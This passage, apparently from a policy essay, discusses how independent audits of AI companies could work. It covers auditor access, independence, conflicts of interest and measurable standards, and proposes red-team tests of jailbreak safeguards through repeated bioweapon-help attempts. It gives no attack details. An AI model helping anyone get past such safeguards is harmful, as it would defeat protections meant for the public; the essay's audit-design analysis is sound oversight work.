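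Supporters of external rules also have to account for the Pentagon dispute, in which the government punished a company for keeping a safety rule. The dispute is a good argument for courts, written findings and expiry dates, but a weaker one for having no law, since the government acted without any AI safety law.

### What an independent audit would need

Almost everyone in this debate now says they want outside checks. The accord includes them, the FRONTIER Act would require them, and Illinois has already approved a law, SB 315, that requires outside evaluation. How much these checks achieve depends on details that a two-page accord can leave out.

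An auditor needs to see what the AI developer sees, including the complete logs of the developer's agents, unpublished test results, the safeguards on models used only internally, and the messages in which staff argued about a release. An auditor who had read only OpenAI's published documents in June 2026 would have found nothing about the Medicare portal. The auditor also needs to be able to visit at short notice.

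The auditor also has to be willing to give bad news to whoever pays the bill. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues tested this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who kept reporting emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution.

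The FRONTIER Act would go some way towards making verification organisations independent of the developers they check. The government would license the organisations and punish them for false statements, and Congress's auditors would report every year on their independence. But each developer would still hire its own verifier, and with perhaps half a dozen customers in the whole market, few verifiers could afford to lose one. Assigning verifiers at random would be an easy improvement.

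Finding qualified people who don't have ties to the companies is harder. After working on the Carnegie report about verifying AI companies, one writer joined Anthropic, another joined the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53, and Ball, an adviser, joined OpenAI. They may all do excellent work there, but in a field this small, an auditor could be applying for a job next year at the company they audit now. A ban on such moves for a year or two would help, but it would also put off some of the best candidates.

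Even an honest auditor can only measure a company against some standard. Gujarat's auditors had a legal limit on emissions, so an honest reading could show that a factory had failed. If an AI company's framework promises "appropriate safeguards" against jailbreaks, an auditor can confirm that the company has safeguards, that a manager approved them and that staff completed the training. The company passes, and the public still doesn't know whether a determined amateur could get past the safeguards in an afternoon. In studies of Responsible Care, outside certification had no measurable effect on chemical plants' emissions or accidents, so audits of this kind may have little effect on AI companies' safety either.

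If the framework promised that fewer than 1% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon would succeed, the auditor could make 300 attempts of its own. If the true rate were 1% or higher, there would be at least about a 95% chance that one or more would succeed, so if none did, that would be good evidence that the company had kept its promise. The audit would be worth paying for because the company could fail it. But the auditor would need skilled attackers, since 300 clumsy attempts would prove very little, and it would have to repeat the test whenever the company changed the model or its filters.

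None of the company frameworks had a target like this when Stelling and colleagues scored them, and SB 53 doesn't require one. A company that expects an audit has good reason to keep its promises vague. A law that requires audits without setting minimum standards could therefore lead to more certificates but weaker frameworks.
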